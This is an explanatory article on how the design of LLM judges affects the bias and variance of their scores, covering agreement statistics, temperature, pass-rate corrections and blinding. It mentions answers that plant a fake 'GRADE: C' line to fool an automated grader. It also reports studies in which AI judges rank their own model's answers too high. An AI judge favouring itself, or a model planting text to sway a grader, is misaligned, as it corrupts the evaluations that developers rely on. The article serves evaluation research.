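# How the design of an LLM judge affects the bias and variance of its scores

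## What an LLM judge does and how its scores can go wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade the output of another model. Developers use judges where no simple program can check an answer, as with summaries, explanations, advice and long conversations. People can grade these too, but they are slow and expensive. Judges make errors of their own. Some errors push scores in the same direction every time (bias), and others make scores vary from one grading to the next (variance). Designers try to control both through what they let the judge see, whether they make it gather evidence before scoring, and which sampling settings they use.

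Two 2023 papers gave the method its present shape. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human experts, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short statement of the criteria, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a score form. The resulting scores for news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, higher than any earlier automatic metric in the comparison.

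### One grading call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot why bread dough rises. The chatbot answers, "Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas. This happens fastest in the fridge." The answer explains the mechanism correctly, but its last sentence is wrong.

The developer's rubric has five levels. A 5 means correct and complete, a 4 means correct with something minor missing, a 3 means the right mechanism with one factual error, a 2 means several errors, and a 1 means the explanation fails. The developer also has a reference answer, which mentions yeast, carbon dioxide and gluten and adds that warmth speeds up the process. Under this rubric, the chatbot's answer earns a 3.

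The grading software pastes the question, the answer, the rubric and the reference answer into one prompt, with an instruction to reason first and finish with a line such as "Score: 3". The judge then generates its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It might write that the account of gas and gluten is correct and that the answer makes a single factual error about cold, which slows yeast down, before ending with the score line. A pattern-matching rule extracts the number 3 from that line and passes it on to whatever average the developer is computing.

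Real systems follow this sequence closely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* documents it for Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. By default, Inspect asks the judge for reasoning followed by "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and extracts the grade from the last such line in the judge's output. It has to use the last line because an answer can contain a planted "GRADE: C", which the judge may repeat while reasoning about it.

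Parsing a judge's output can change the reported score. When Inspect cannot read a judge's verdict, it does not retry and leaves the answer out of the average. In the worked example in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, four samples produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one software error and one unreadable verdict, and the reported accuracy is one out of two. Leaving out unreadable verdicts does little harm if they occur at random, but they may not. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 210 short science answers, and 30 of its outputs failed to parse. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions dropped out of the data entirely.

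Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgment. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort them into three types. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict. With an analytic rubric, it scores each dimension of quality separately. With an atomic rubric, it answers a set of yes-or-no items. They class MT-Bench as holistic, G-Eval as analytic and the medical benchmark HealthBench as atomic. The bread rubric is holistic. An atomic version would have separate items for whether the answer names carbon dioxide, mentions gluten, and gets the effect of temperature right.

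### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-guided grading

In pointwise grading, the judge scores the bread answer by itself on a scale. The scale usually runs from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges for software engineering tasks. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers about dough and names the better one or declares a tie.

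Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and grading each answer separately, which is called pointwise grading. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so six models need 15 comparisons per question, while pointwise grading needs six calls. But pointwise scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the developer changes the judge model.

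Either format becomes reference-guided when the prompt includes a reference answer. For example, Scale Labs grades Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions with short, definite answers, by having o3-mini extract the final answer from each response and compare it with the reference. References matter most when the answer being graded could mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each with the candidate answers shown in both orders, and found that it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6. Showing it a solution that it had worked out earlier, without seeing the candidate answers, cut it to 3. Twenty trials is a tiny sample, but it is plausible that the candidate answers misled GPT-4, since it misgraded some problems that it solved correctly when asked separately.

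### Bias and run-to-run variance

Bias is error that pushes scores in one direction, no matter how often the grading is repeated. Run-to-run variance is how much the scores vary when the same judge grades the same answer repeatedly with the same prompt. Here are two invented judges, each grading the bread answer six times. The right score is 3.

| | Six scores | Mean | Average error | Standard deviation |
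|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Judge B | 2, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Judge A gives consistent but wrong scores. Judge B's scores are right on average, but any single score is more likely than not to be wrong. Averaging more runs reduces Judge B's error but not Judge A's. A developer who checks only whether the scores repeat will choose Judge A.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. In Zhu's data, the judge marked ten-item checklists and was too lenient by an average of 0.46 items per answer. It credited 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its mistakes were lenient. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that closely resemble Judge A. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across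 repeated gradings, but clearly favoured answers in one position.

Whether a judge's error counts as bias or variance depends partly on what the tester holds fixed. If a judge always prefers the first answer, that preference is pure bias as long as the order stays the same. If the software shuffles the order before each call, the same preference causes variance, and averaging the scores removes much of it.

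### Measures of agreement and reliability

Percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans on MT-Bench excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues also report agreement with ties included, counting a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped. On that measure, GPT-4 agrees with humans 66% of the time, and humans agree with each other 63% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

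*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines flip rate as the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge picks answer A in 40 of 50 trials and answer B in 10, the flip rate is 0.20. Two fresh runs disagree more often than that, 32% of the time in this example. With only two possible verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 0.5. A judge that always repeats its verdict has a flip rate of zero, however biased it is.

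Order inconsistency is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two answers swap places. A noisy judge with no preference for either position will also change some verdicts between two calls, so we can't attribute all of the inconsistency to position without also measuring how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

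Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose a judge and a human each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 86. Chance would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The customary labels, which *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) takes from Landis and Koch, are slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). These labels are conventions, and kappa can be low just because one category dominates, as in the example.

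Correcting agreement for chance often lowers it substantially. Yagubyan found that two judges agreed on 76% of questions, with a kappa of 0.51. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Norman and colleagues report a wider gap on MT-Bench, where their best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure leaves out the items that humans called a tie. Correcting 84.9% for chance would give a kappa of about 0.70 if there were only two verdicts and both were equally common.

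Quadratic weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. A disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which tests judges on investment rationales, uses it for this reason on a five-point rubric. Readers can interpret it like ordinary kappa, but it can be high even when many scores differ by one point.

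Intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It has two main forms, which *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets side by side. With n answers and k judges:

consistency ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

MSR measures variation between answers, and MSE measures the leftover variation. The absolute-agreement form adds k × (MSC − MSE) / n to the denominator, where MSC measures variation between judges. If one judge scores four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, the consistency ICC is 1.00 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. A developer can use the consistency form if they only need a ranking, but not if they need a pass mark, because it doesn't detect a uniformly strict judge, which will fail too many answers. Ordinary correlation doesn't detect one either, as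 *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out.

An ICC near 1 is good, and Yagubyan treats anything under 0.60 as poor to moderate. The "raters" in that study are 50 repeated runs of one judge, so the ICC measures run-to-run scatter and does not reveal a bias common to all the runs. Any ratio of this type also depends on how varied the answers are. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and got values from 0.01 to 0.68 on a related reliability coefficient by changing only the spread of quality among the answers. ICCs from different sets of answers are therefore hard to compare.

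### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by swapping the order of two near-equal answers, both from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Norman and colleagues tested newer judges by measuring how far the win rate of one position was from 0.5. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

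Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers whatever their quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026, the correlation between extra length and winning never exceeded 0.011. That is encouraging, but the correlation was measured on ordinary answers, so these judges might still prefer deliberately padded ones.

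Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than other judges rate the same answers. The 2023 papers raised the possibility of self-preference but could not confirm or rule it out. Developers can introduce it without noticing, because Inspect uses the model under evaluation as the judge by default unless they specify one.

### Three design choices and the reasons for them

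Information restriction means withholding something from the judge, such as the author's name, the reasoning behind an answer or the competing answers. Blinding is the form that hides who or what produced the answer. The usual argument for restriction is that withheld information cannot influence the judge, whereas an instruction to ignore it may not work. The standard MT-Bench prompt told judges to disregard order, length and the assistants' names, but Claude-v1 still favoured the first answer in 75.0% of pairs. That figure fell to 11.2% when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, which suggests that much of the preference came from the label "Assistant A". The risk of restriction is withholding something useful, such as a reference answer.

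Separating evidence from scoring means adding an evidence extraction step, which lists relevant passages, strengths and errors without giving a score. For the bread answer, the list would include the gas and the gluten as strengths and the fridge as an error. This is meant to make the judge base its verdict on the list, whereas a judge working in one pass might form an impression first and then write reasons to fit it. Designers must also decide on source access, that is, whether the scoring step can still read the original answer. Without source access, fluent prose is less likely to sway the score, but if the extraction step misses the fridge error, the scoring step cannot catch it. G-Eval's evaluation steps are a forerunner of this design, although they set out a procedure and don't extract evidence. They helped only a little, as Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.514 with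 the steps and 0.500 without them.

Fixing the decoding settings mostly means lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Suppose a judge about to write its score gives a 60% probability to "3", 30% to "4" and 10% to "2". Over many runs at temperature 1, it will write each score about that often. Greedy decoding, which temperature 0 is meant to produce, always picks the most probable token, so the judge writes "3". The reason usually given for lowering the temperature is repeatability. UK AISI recommends temperature 0 for this reason but warns that runs can still disagree somewhat. If "4" had been the most probable token, greedy decoding would have made the judge behave like Judge A.

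G-Eval instead used the whole distribution, multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results, which gives 3.2 in this example. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 times at temperature 1. Inspect now drops the temperature setting, with a warning, whenever an OpenAI model reasons before it answers, so users can't choose the temperature for those judges.

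## What statistical theory predicts about the three designs

A simple model splits the score that a judge gives an answer into four parts:

score = true quality + judge offset + judge-by-item error + run noise

True quality is the score the answer should get under the rubric. The judge offset is the judge's average leniency or strictness over all answers. Judge-by-item error is the error the judge repeats every time it grades a particular answer, for instance because it fails to account for cold slowing yeast. Run noise is the remaining error, and its variance is the run-to-run variance. The offset and the judge-by-item error both count as bias because repeating the grading removes neither. Over a large benchmark, however, judge-by-item errors average out because they raise some scores and lower others, while the offset remains.

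*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to this type of model for the different answers a tested system gives to the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for prompt wording and temperature. The four-part version is enough to work out most of what the three designs can and can't do.

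### The error in a benchmark average

Suppose a judge grades N answers K times each, and the developer averages everything. Averaging the K gradings of one answer divides the run variance by K and changes nothing else about that answer. Averaging over N independent answers then divides what remains by N. The offset is the same constant in every score, so it comes through both steps at full size. This gives

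variance of the average = item variance / N + run variance / (N × K)

expected value of the average = true average + offset

Item variance here means the variance of true quality and judge-by-item error together.

Suppose a judge grades 200 answers, with an item spread (standard deviation) of 1.0, run noise of 0.6 and an offset of 0.3. With one grading per answer, the standard error of the average score is the square root of (1.00 + 0.36) / 200, or 0.082. With ten gradings per answer, it is the square root of (1.00 + 0.036) / 200, or 0.072, and even infinitely many gradings would only lower it to 0.071. The average is still 0.3 too high, so the typical total error, which includes this offset, falls only from 0.311 to 0.309. Using the same 2,000 calls to grade 2,000 different answers once each would lower the standard error to 0.026.

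*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that, in general, more repeats stop helping once the run variance divided by K is much smaller than the item variance. Miller derived this for repeated answers from a tested model, but the algebra is the same for repeated gradings. Repeats can matter more than they do above. In Miller's example, scores are 0 or 1 and the chance of a 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the run variance is twice the item variance. Two repeats then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

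Smaller error bars can mislead when there is an offset. In the example with 200 answers, a 95% confidence interval from single gradings contains the true average only about 5% of the time, because its centre is off by 0.3 and it extends only 0.16 either way. With ten gradings, the interval is narrower and contains the true average only about 1% of the time. Messing found a milder form of this in a simulation using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five prompt wordings. Nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt covered that target reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time at 2,000.

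The calculations above treat the 200 answers as a sample from a larger population of questions. A developer who cares only about these 200 can drop the item variance, and then ten repeats cut the standard error from 0.042 to 0.013. But the judge-by-item errors then no longer average out in expectation, and their mean over the 200 answers becomes another fixed error.

Using different judges does reduce the offset. If a developer draws M judges at random from a panel of P, the offsets contribute

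(variance of the offsets / M) × (P − M) / (P − 1)

to the variance of the average, which is zero when all P judges take part. Zhu and colleagues show that this needn't cost more. Five judges can take turns, each grading 40 of the 200 answers, and their offsets relative to the panel cancel for the price of 200 calls. Any leniency that all five judges share is untouched.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

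Developers more often want to know which of two systems is better. If both answer the same questions, much of the item variance disappears, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. For two systems with the same item variance, whose item-level scores have a correlation of r,

variance of the gap = 2 × item variance × (1 − r) / N + 2 × run variance / (N × K)

Run noise is independent from one grading to another, so it doesn't cancel in the gap. With the earlier numbers and r = 0.9, the items contribute 0.20 and run noise contributes 0.72 to the variance of the gap, before the division by 200. Run noise is therefore 78% of the variance, compared with 26% for a single average. Grading each answer ten times reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.068 to 0.037.

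*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the same effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the gap between two typical models is about 6 percentage points if the analyst ignores the pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. A program checks the code, so the noise there comes from the tested models, and an LLM judge would add its own noise.

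The judge's offset cancels in a comparison if it is the same for both systems. That assumption is probably fair for general leniency but not for self-preference. If a judge adds 0.3 to the scores of its own model's answers, the difference between that model's score and the other system's shifts by the full 0.3.

### Pass rates and how to correct them

For pass/fail grading a constant offset is the wrong picture, because a judge can only be too lenient on bad answers and too strict on good ones. Two numbers describe it. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes

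observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, which means it passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of a system's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% of them (45% that are correct and 15% that are incorrect). If 90% are correct, it passes 84%. It therefore overstates the weaker system's pass rate by 10 points and understates the stronger system's by 6. Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out only when 75% of the answers are correct.

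Collecting the terms in θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, turns the relation into a straight line whose slope is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is 0.6 here, so a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 6. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

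θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, which is 50%, as it should be.

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-graded answers, which adds variance. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and people grade another 200, finding 100 correct and 100 incorrect. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive, the corrected 50% has a standard error of about 5.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected 60%. The correction is still worthwhile because it removes a bias of 10 points. But the variance grows with 1/J², so the correction quickly becomes less useful for weaker judges. At J = 0, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its scores can't be corrected.

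Reusing one correction for several systems is riskier. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of answers changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Suppose instead that system B writes more persuasive wrong answers than system A, so that the judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. In truth, 50% of A's answers and 45% of B's are correct, but the judge passes 60% of A's and 68% of B's. Correcting both pass rates with the sensitivity and specificity measured on A gives estimates of 50% for A and 63% for B, which increases the worse system's lead from 8 points to 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, Mistral Large as judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's.

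PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It takes the average human label on a sample of each system's answers and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts. It needs new labels for every system, and Lee and colleagues object that methods of this family become biased if the labelled answers differ in kind from the rest. The choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen depends on which method's assumption is easier to defend. A developer can check Rogan–Gladen's assumption only by labelling some answers from each system, which reduces the amount of labelling the method saves.

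Even correcting each agent's score separately can make a comparison between them less accurate. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two web-browsing agents on 300 tasks. Under one setting, their judge underestimated one agent's success rate by 6.50 percentage points and the other's by 5.83, so the error in the gap was only 0.67 points. They then corrected each rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity for that agent, which changed the errors to −1.52 and +5.37 points. Both rates were now closer to the truth, but the error in the gap had grown to 6.89 points.

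Hiding the author's name restricts the information a judge sees. If this makes the judge's errors more alike across systems, more of the error cancels when systems are compared, and one set of human labels can be used for several systems. Blinding could therefore be worthwhile even if the judge stayed just as lenient on average.

### Temperature and single-token verdicts

Before a language model picks a token, it assigns every candidate a raw number called a logit. For a verdict v with logit a(v), the probability at temperature T is

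P(v) = exp(a(v) / T) / sum over all verdicts j of exp(a(j) / T)

Dividing P(u) by P(v) leaves exp((a(u) − a(v)) / T). This ratio is above 1 whenever u has the larger logit, whatever the temperature. So temperature never changes the order of the verdicts. It only changes how far apart they are. For the judge that gave 60% to "3", 30% to "4" and 10% to "2" at temperature 1, the formula gives:

| Temperature | P("2") | P("3") | P("4") | Mean score | Standard deviation |
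|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 3.17 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 3.14 | 0.71 |

In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) infer from the fixed order that temperature mainly affects variance and reproducibility and has little effect on average accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also expect a higher temperature to add run noise and leave the offset unchanged "to first order".

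That is a reasonable approximation, but it doesn't always hold. The mean score in the table changes even though "3" remains the most likely score. Temperature 0 replaces each distribution with its most likely score, and the resulting errors may not cancel across a benchmark. Miller gives an example that applies directly to judges. Suppose a judge answers "pass" or "fail" in a single token, with pass probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the answers. At temperature 1, it passes 67% of them on average. At temperature 0, it passes every answer whose pass probability is above one half, which is 75% of them, so the pass rate rises by 8 points for the same set of answers.

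Miller also shows that lowering the temperature can leave the variance of a benchmark average unchanged. If the pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single sampled verdict has a variance of 1/4, and repeated grading can remove two thirds of that. At temperature 0 the variance is still 1/4, but it all comes from differences between answers, so repeated grading can't reduce it. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone and averaging repeated verdicts instead. Developers may still want temperature 0 to make results reproducible, but they have no reason to expect a more accurate average from it.

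### Why the order can change when the judge reasons first

The argument about order does not hold for most judges, because they write some reasoning before the verdict. The softmax formula applies to each token in turn. The probability of a "pass" is the sum, over every piece of reasoning the judge might write, of the probability of that reasoning times the probability of "pass" after it. Changing the temperature keeps the order of the tokens at each step, but it can change the order of the sums for the different verdicts.

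Suppose the judge can take three reasoning paths when grading an answer, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The 0.40 path ends in "pass" and the other two end in "fail", so at temperature 1 the judge fails the answer 60% of the time. If greedy decoding follows the most probable path, it returns "pass" every time. If one early token decides which path the judge takes, the probability of "fail" falls as the temperature drops, from 60% at temperature 1 to 54% at 0.5, 42% at 0.25 and zero at 0.

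If this judge graded the answer repeatedly, its flip rate would be zero at temperature 0 and 0.40 at temperature 1. The scatter at temperature 1 represents the judge more accurately, because the judge is close to undecided about the answer. Messing argues more generally that greedy decoding (temperature 0) hides the spread of possible outputs, and that over a long reasoning text it can lock in early tokens that don't represent the wider distribution. Greedy decoding may also miss the most probable complete text, since it picks each token without looking ahead.

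Sampling several times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise between runs and favours the judge's more probable verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. In this example, a majority of 11 samples returns "fail" about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If the answer deserves a "pass", voting is therefore wrong more often than a single sample, and greedy decoding is right only by luck.

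### The most likely score and the average score

Greedy decoding reports the most likely score and discards the rest of the distribution. Suppose the judge from the temperature table scores a second answer with 60% probability on "3", 10% on "4" and 30% on "2". The most likely score is 3 for both answers, so they tie. Their probability-weighted means are 3.2 and 2.8, which put the first answer ahead. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses cases like this to prove that the most likely score can erase differences that the mean keeps. But the mean also discards information. A judge that puts 50% on "2" and 50% on "4" has the same mean, 3, as a judge that puts 100% on "3".

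Pass/fail verdicts lose even more information. Under greedy decoding, a judge that assigns "yes" a probability of 51% and one that assigns it 99% both print "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the printed verdict as a one-bit degradation of the underlying probability. It instead uses the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which software can compute from a single call if the provider returns token probabilities. For a judge that doesn't reason first, this removes the run noise from sampling, because it gives the average that infinitely many repeats would approach.

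The evidence mostly favours the mean score over the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of its advantage came from ties, which the paper counted as half a point. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. The mean picked the better answer in about 70% of those tied pairs.

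Reasoning before scoring undermines this method. The judge's explanation usually determines the score before the judge writes it, so almost all the probability falls on one number. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the standard deviation of its score distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score still depends on which explanation the judge happens to write, so a developer has to sample several explanations to average over that uncertainty. In the same study, dropping the explanation improved pointwise scoring on RewardBench. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.5 points when the mean was used as the score and 1.4 points when the most likely score was used. These judges are old and their explanations were brief, so the result may not hold for current models that reason at length.

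### What hiding and extracting can do to information

Restriction and extraction both change what reaches the scoring step, and information theory sets a limit on what either can achieve. The mutual information between two things, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data-processing inequality says that if a record is made from an answer and nothing else, then

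I(quality; record) ≤ I(quality; answer)

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) applies this to text evaluation: a transformation with no access to further information about the task can preserve or reduce what a text reveals, but cannot add to it.

In a hypothetical set of bread answers, half contain the fridge error. An extraction step lists the error for 80% of the answers that have it and never lists it for the others. A perfect judge reading the answers would sort them all correctly and get one bit of information from each. A perfect judge reading only the lists would be right 90% of the time and get 0.61 bits per answer, and no rubric or scoring prompt could recover the rest.

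The same reasoning applies to restricting what the judge sees. A judge that sees an answer and its author's name has at least as much information as one that sees only the answer. Hiding the name could never help a perfect judge, because such a judge could ignore it.

A more practical theory takes into account that real judges are imperfect. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure the information that a limited class of models can use, which processing can increase. The standard example is encryption, from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). An encrypted text contains as much information as the original, but a model that can't break the code can't use any of it until the text is decrypted. Similarly, a good extraction step might make the information in a long transcript more usable by pulling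 out the six lines that matter.

This theory still assumes that a model can ignore an input, which *Data Checklist* (2024) calls optional ignorance. A prompted judge may not be able to, as Claude-v1's preference for the label "Assistant A" suggests. Even an input that helps a model on average can make its predictions worse on a single example, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information is then negative. Hiding an item therefore helps only if real judges misuse it, so the case for hiding it depends on evidence of that misuse.

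A judge can misuse system names even when they make its individual verdicts more accurate. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and system B 40%, and the judge can't check the answers but knows both reputations. If it passes everything from A and fails everything from B, its verdicts are right 70% of the time. If it can't see the names, the best it can do is pass everything, which is right 60% of the time. But with the names visible, the measured gap between the systems is 100 points instead of the true 40, and it would stay at 100 if B improved. A developer who tests blinding only by per-answer accuracy could conclude that it does harm.

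The inequality applies only if the extraction step produces the record from the answer alone. An extraction step that uses a reference answer, a search tool or a stronger model can add information that the scoring step would otherwise lack. The limit also doesn't apply if the scoring step has access to the source, because it then loses no information.

Extraction also has its own run noise. Suppose the extraction step lists the fridge error in 80% of runs, and the scoring step always gives a 3 if the error is listed and a 4 if it isn't. The final scores have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and all of that variation comes from extraction. A developer who saves one record and repeats only the scoring will measure a run-to-run variance of zero.

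### Predictions that experiments can test

- Hiding the author's name should change the gap between systems, by an amount that depends on how strongly the judge reacts to names, and should have little effect on run noise. If a judge already ignores names, nothing should happen.
- Hiding a correct reference answer should make scores worse, most of all on questions the judge can't solve. Hiding an answer's persuasive but faulty reasoning could make them better.
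- Extraction without source access should help most when the answers are long or written to impress and the judge is weak. It should hurt when the judge is strong enough to read the answer well and the extraction step misses errors. A strong judge that scored better from records made by an equally strong model, without extra sources, would suggest that it was misusing something in the original answers.
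- Lowering the temperature should reduce scatter between runs in nearly all cases. Average scores may move a little in either direction. For a judge that answers in one token, the most common verdict on each item should stay the same at every temperature, apart from sampling error, but for a judge that reasons first it can change on close calls.
- Averaging several sampled gradings should separate close answers better than one greedy grading does. The benefit should be larger for comparisons on shared questions than for a single system's average, and no number of repeats should remove a judge's leniency.

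## Experiments that hide or reveal who wrote an answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found strong self-preference among LLM judges of medical answers even when model names were hidden. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked through the OpenEvidence platform. The same eight models then judged the answers. For each question, every judge saw all eight answers in shuffled order, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from first to eighth with no ties.

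### Measuring self-preference on a fixed answer

A judge that puts its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may really be the best. To separate the two, Ansari and colleagues compare the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means self-preference. If the other seven judges rank an answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4, which averages 4, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2, the bias is +2. If a weak answer averages 7 with the other judges and the model that wrote it ranks it 6, the bias is +1, even though that model ranks five other answers higher.

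Over all questions and judges, the bias averaged +1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges had a positive bias, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of the competing answers, which is an average rank of about 1.7. The other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 4.7.

Counting wins would have missed some of this self-preference. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers above only 18.8% and 30.2% of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower. Rubric scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower, presumably because it scores all answers strictly. Using ranks removes the effect of a judge's overall strictness.

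The measure limits how much bias a strong model can show. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its bias could not have been much above 1.0, and it came out at 0.97. Ansari and colleagues nevertheless cite Opus 5's middling bias as a sign that self-preference does not follow answer quality.

Doctors have not finished their blinded review of the answers, so there is no human standard for deciding which judge is right. A single judge, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, could in principle be right about its own answers while the other seven are wrong. But the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers. Eight ranks average 4.5 in any order, and the win rates imply that the judges gave their own answers an average rank of 3.43. On average, the judges therefore ranked their own answers 1.07 places too high. The rest of the 1.22-place difference arises because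 a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down.

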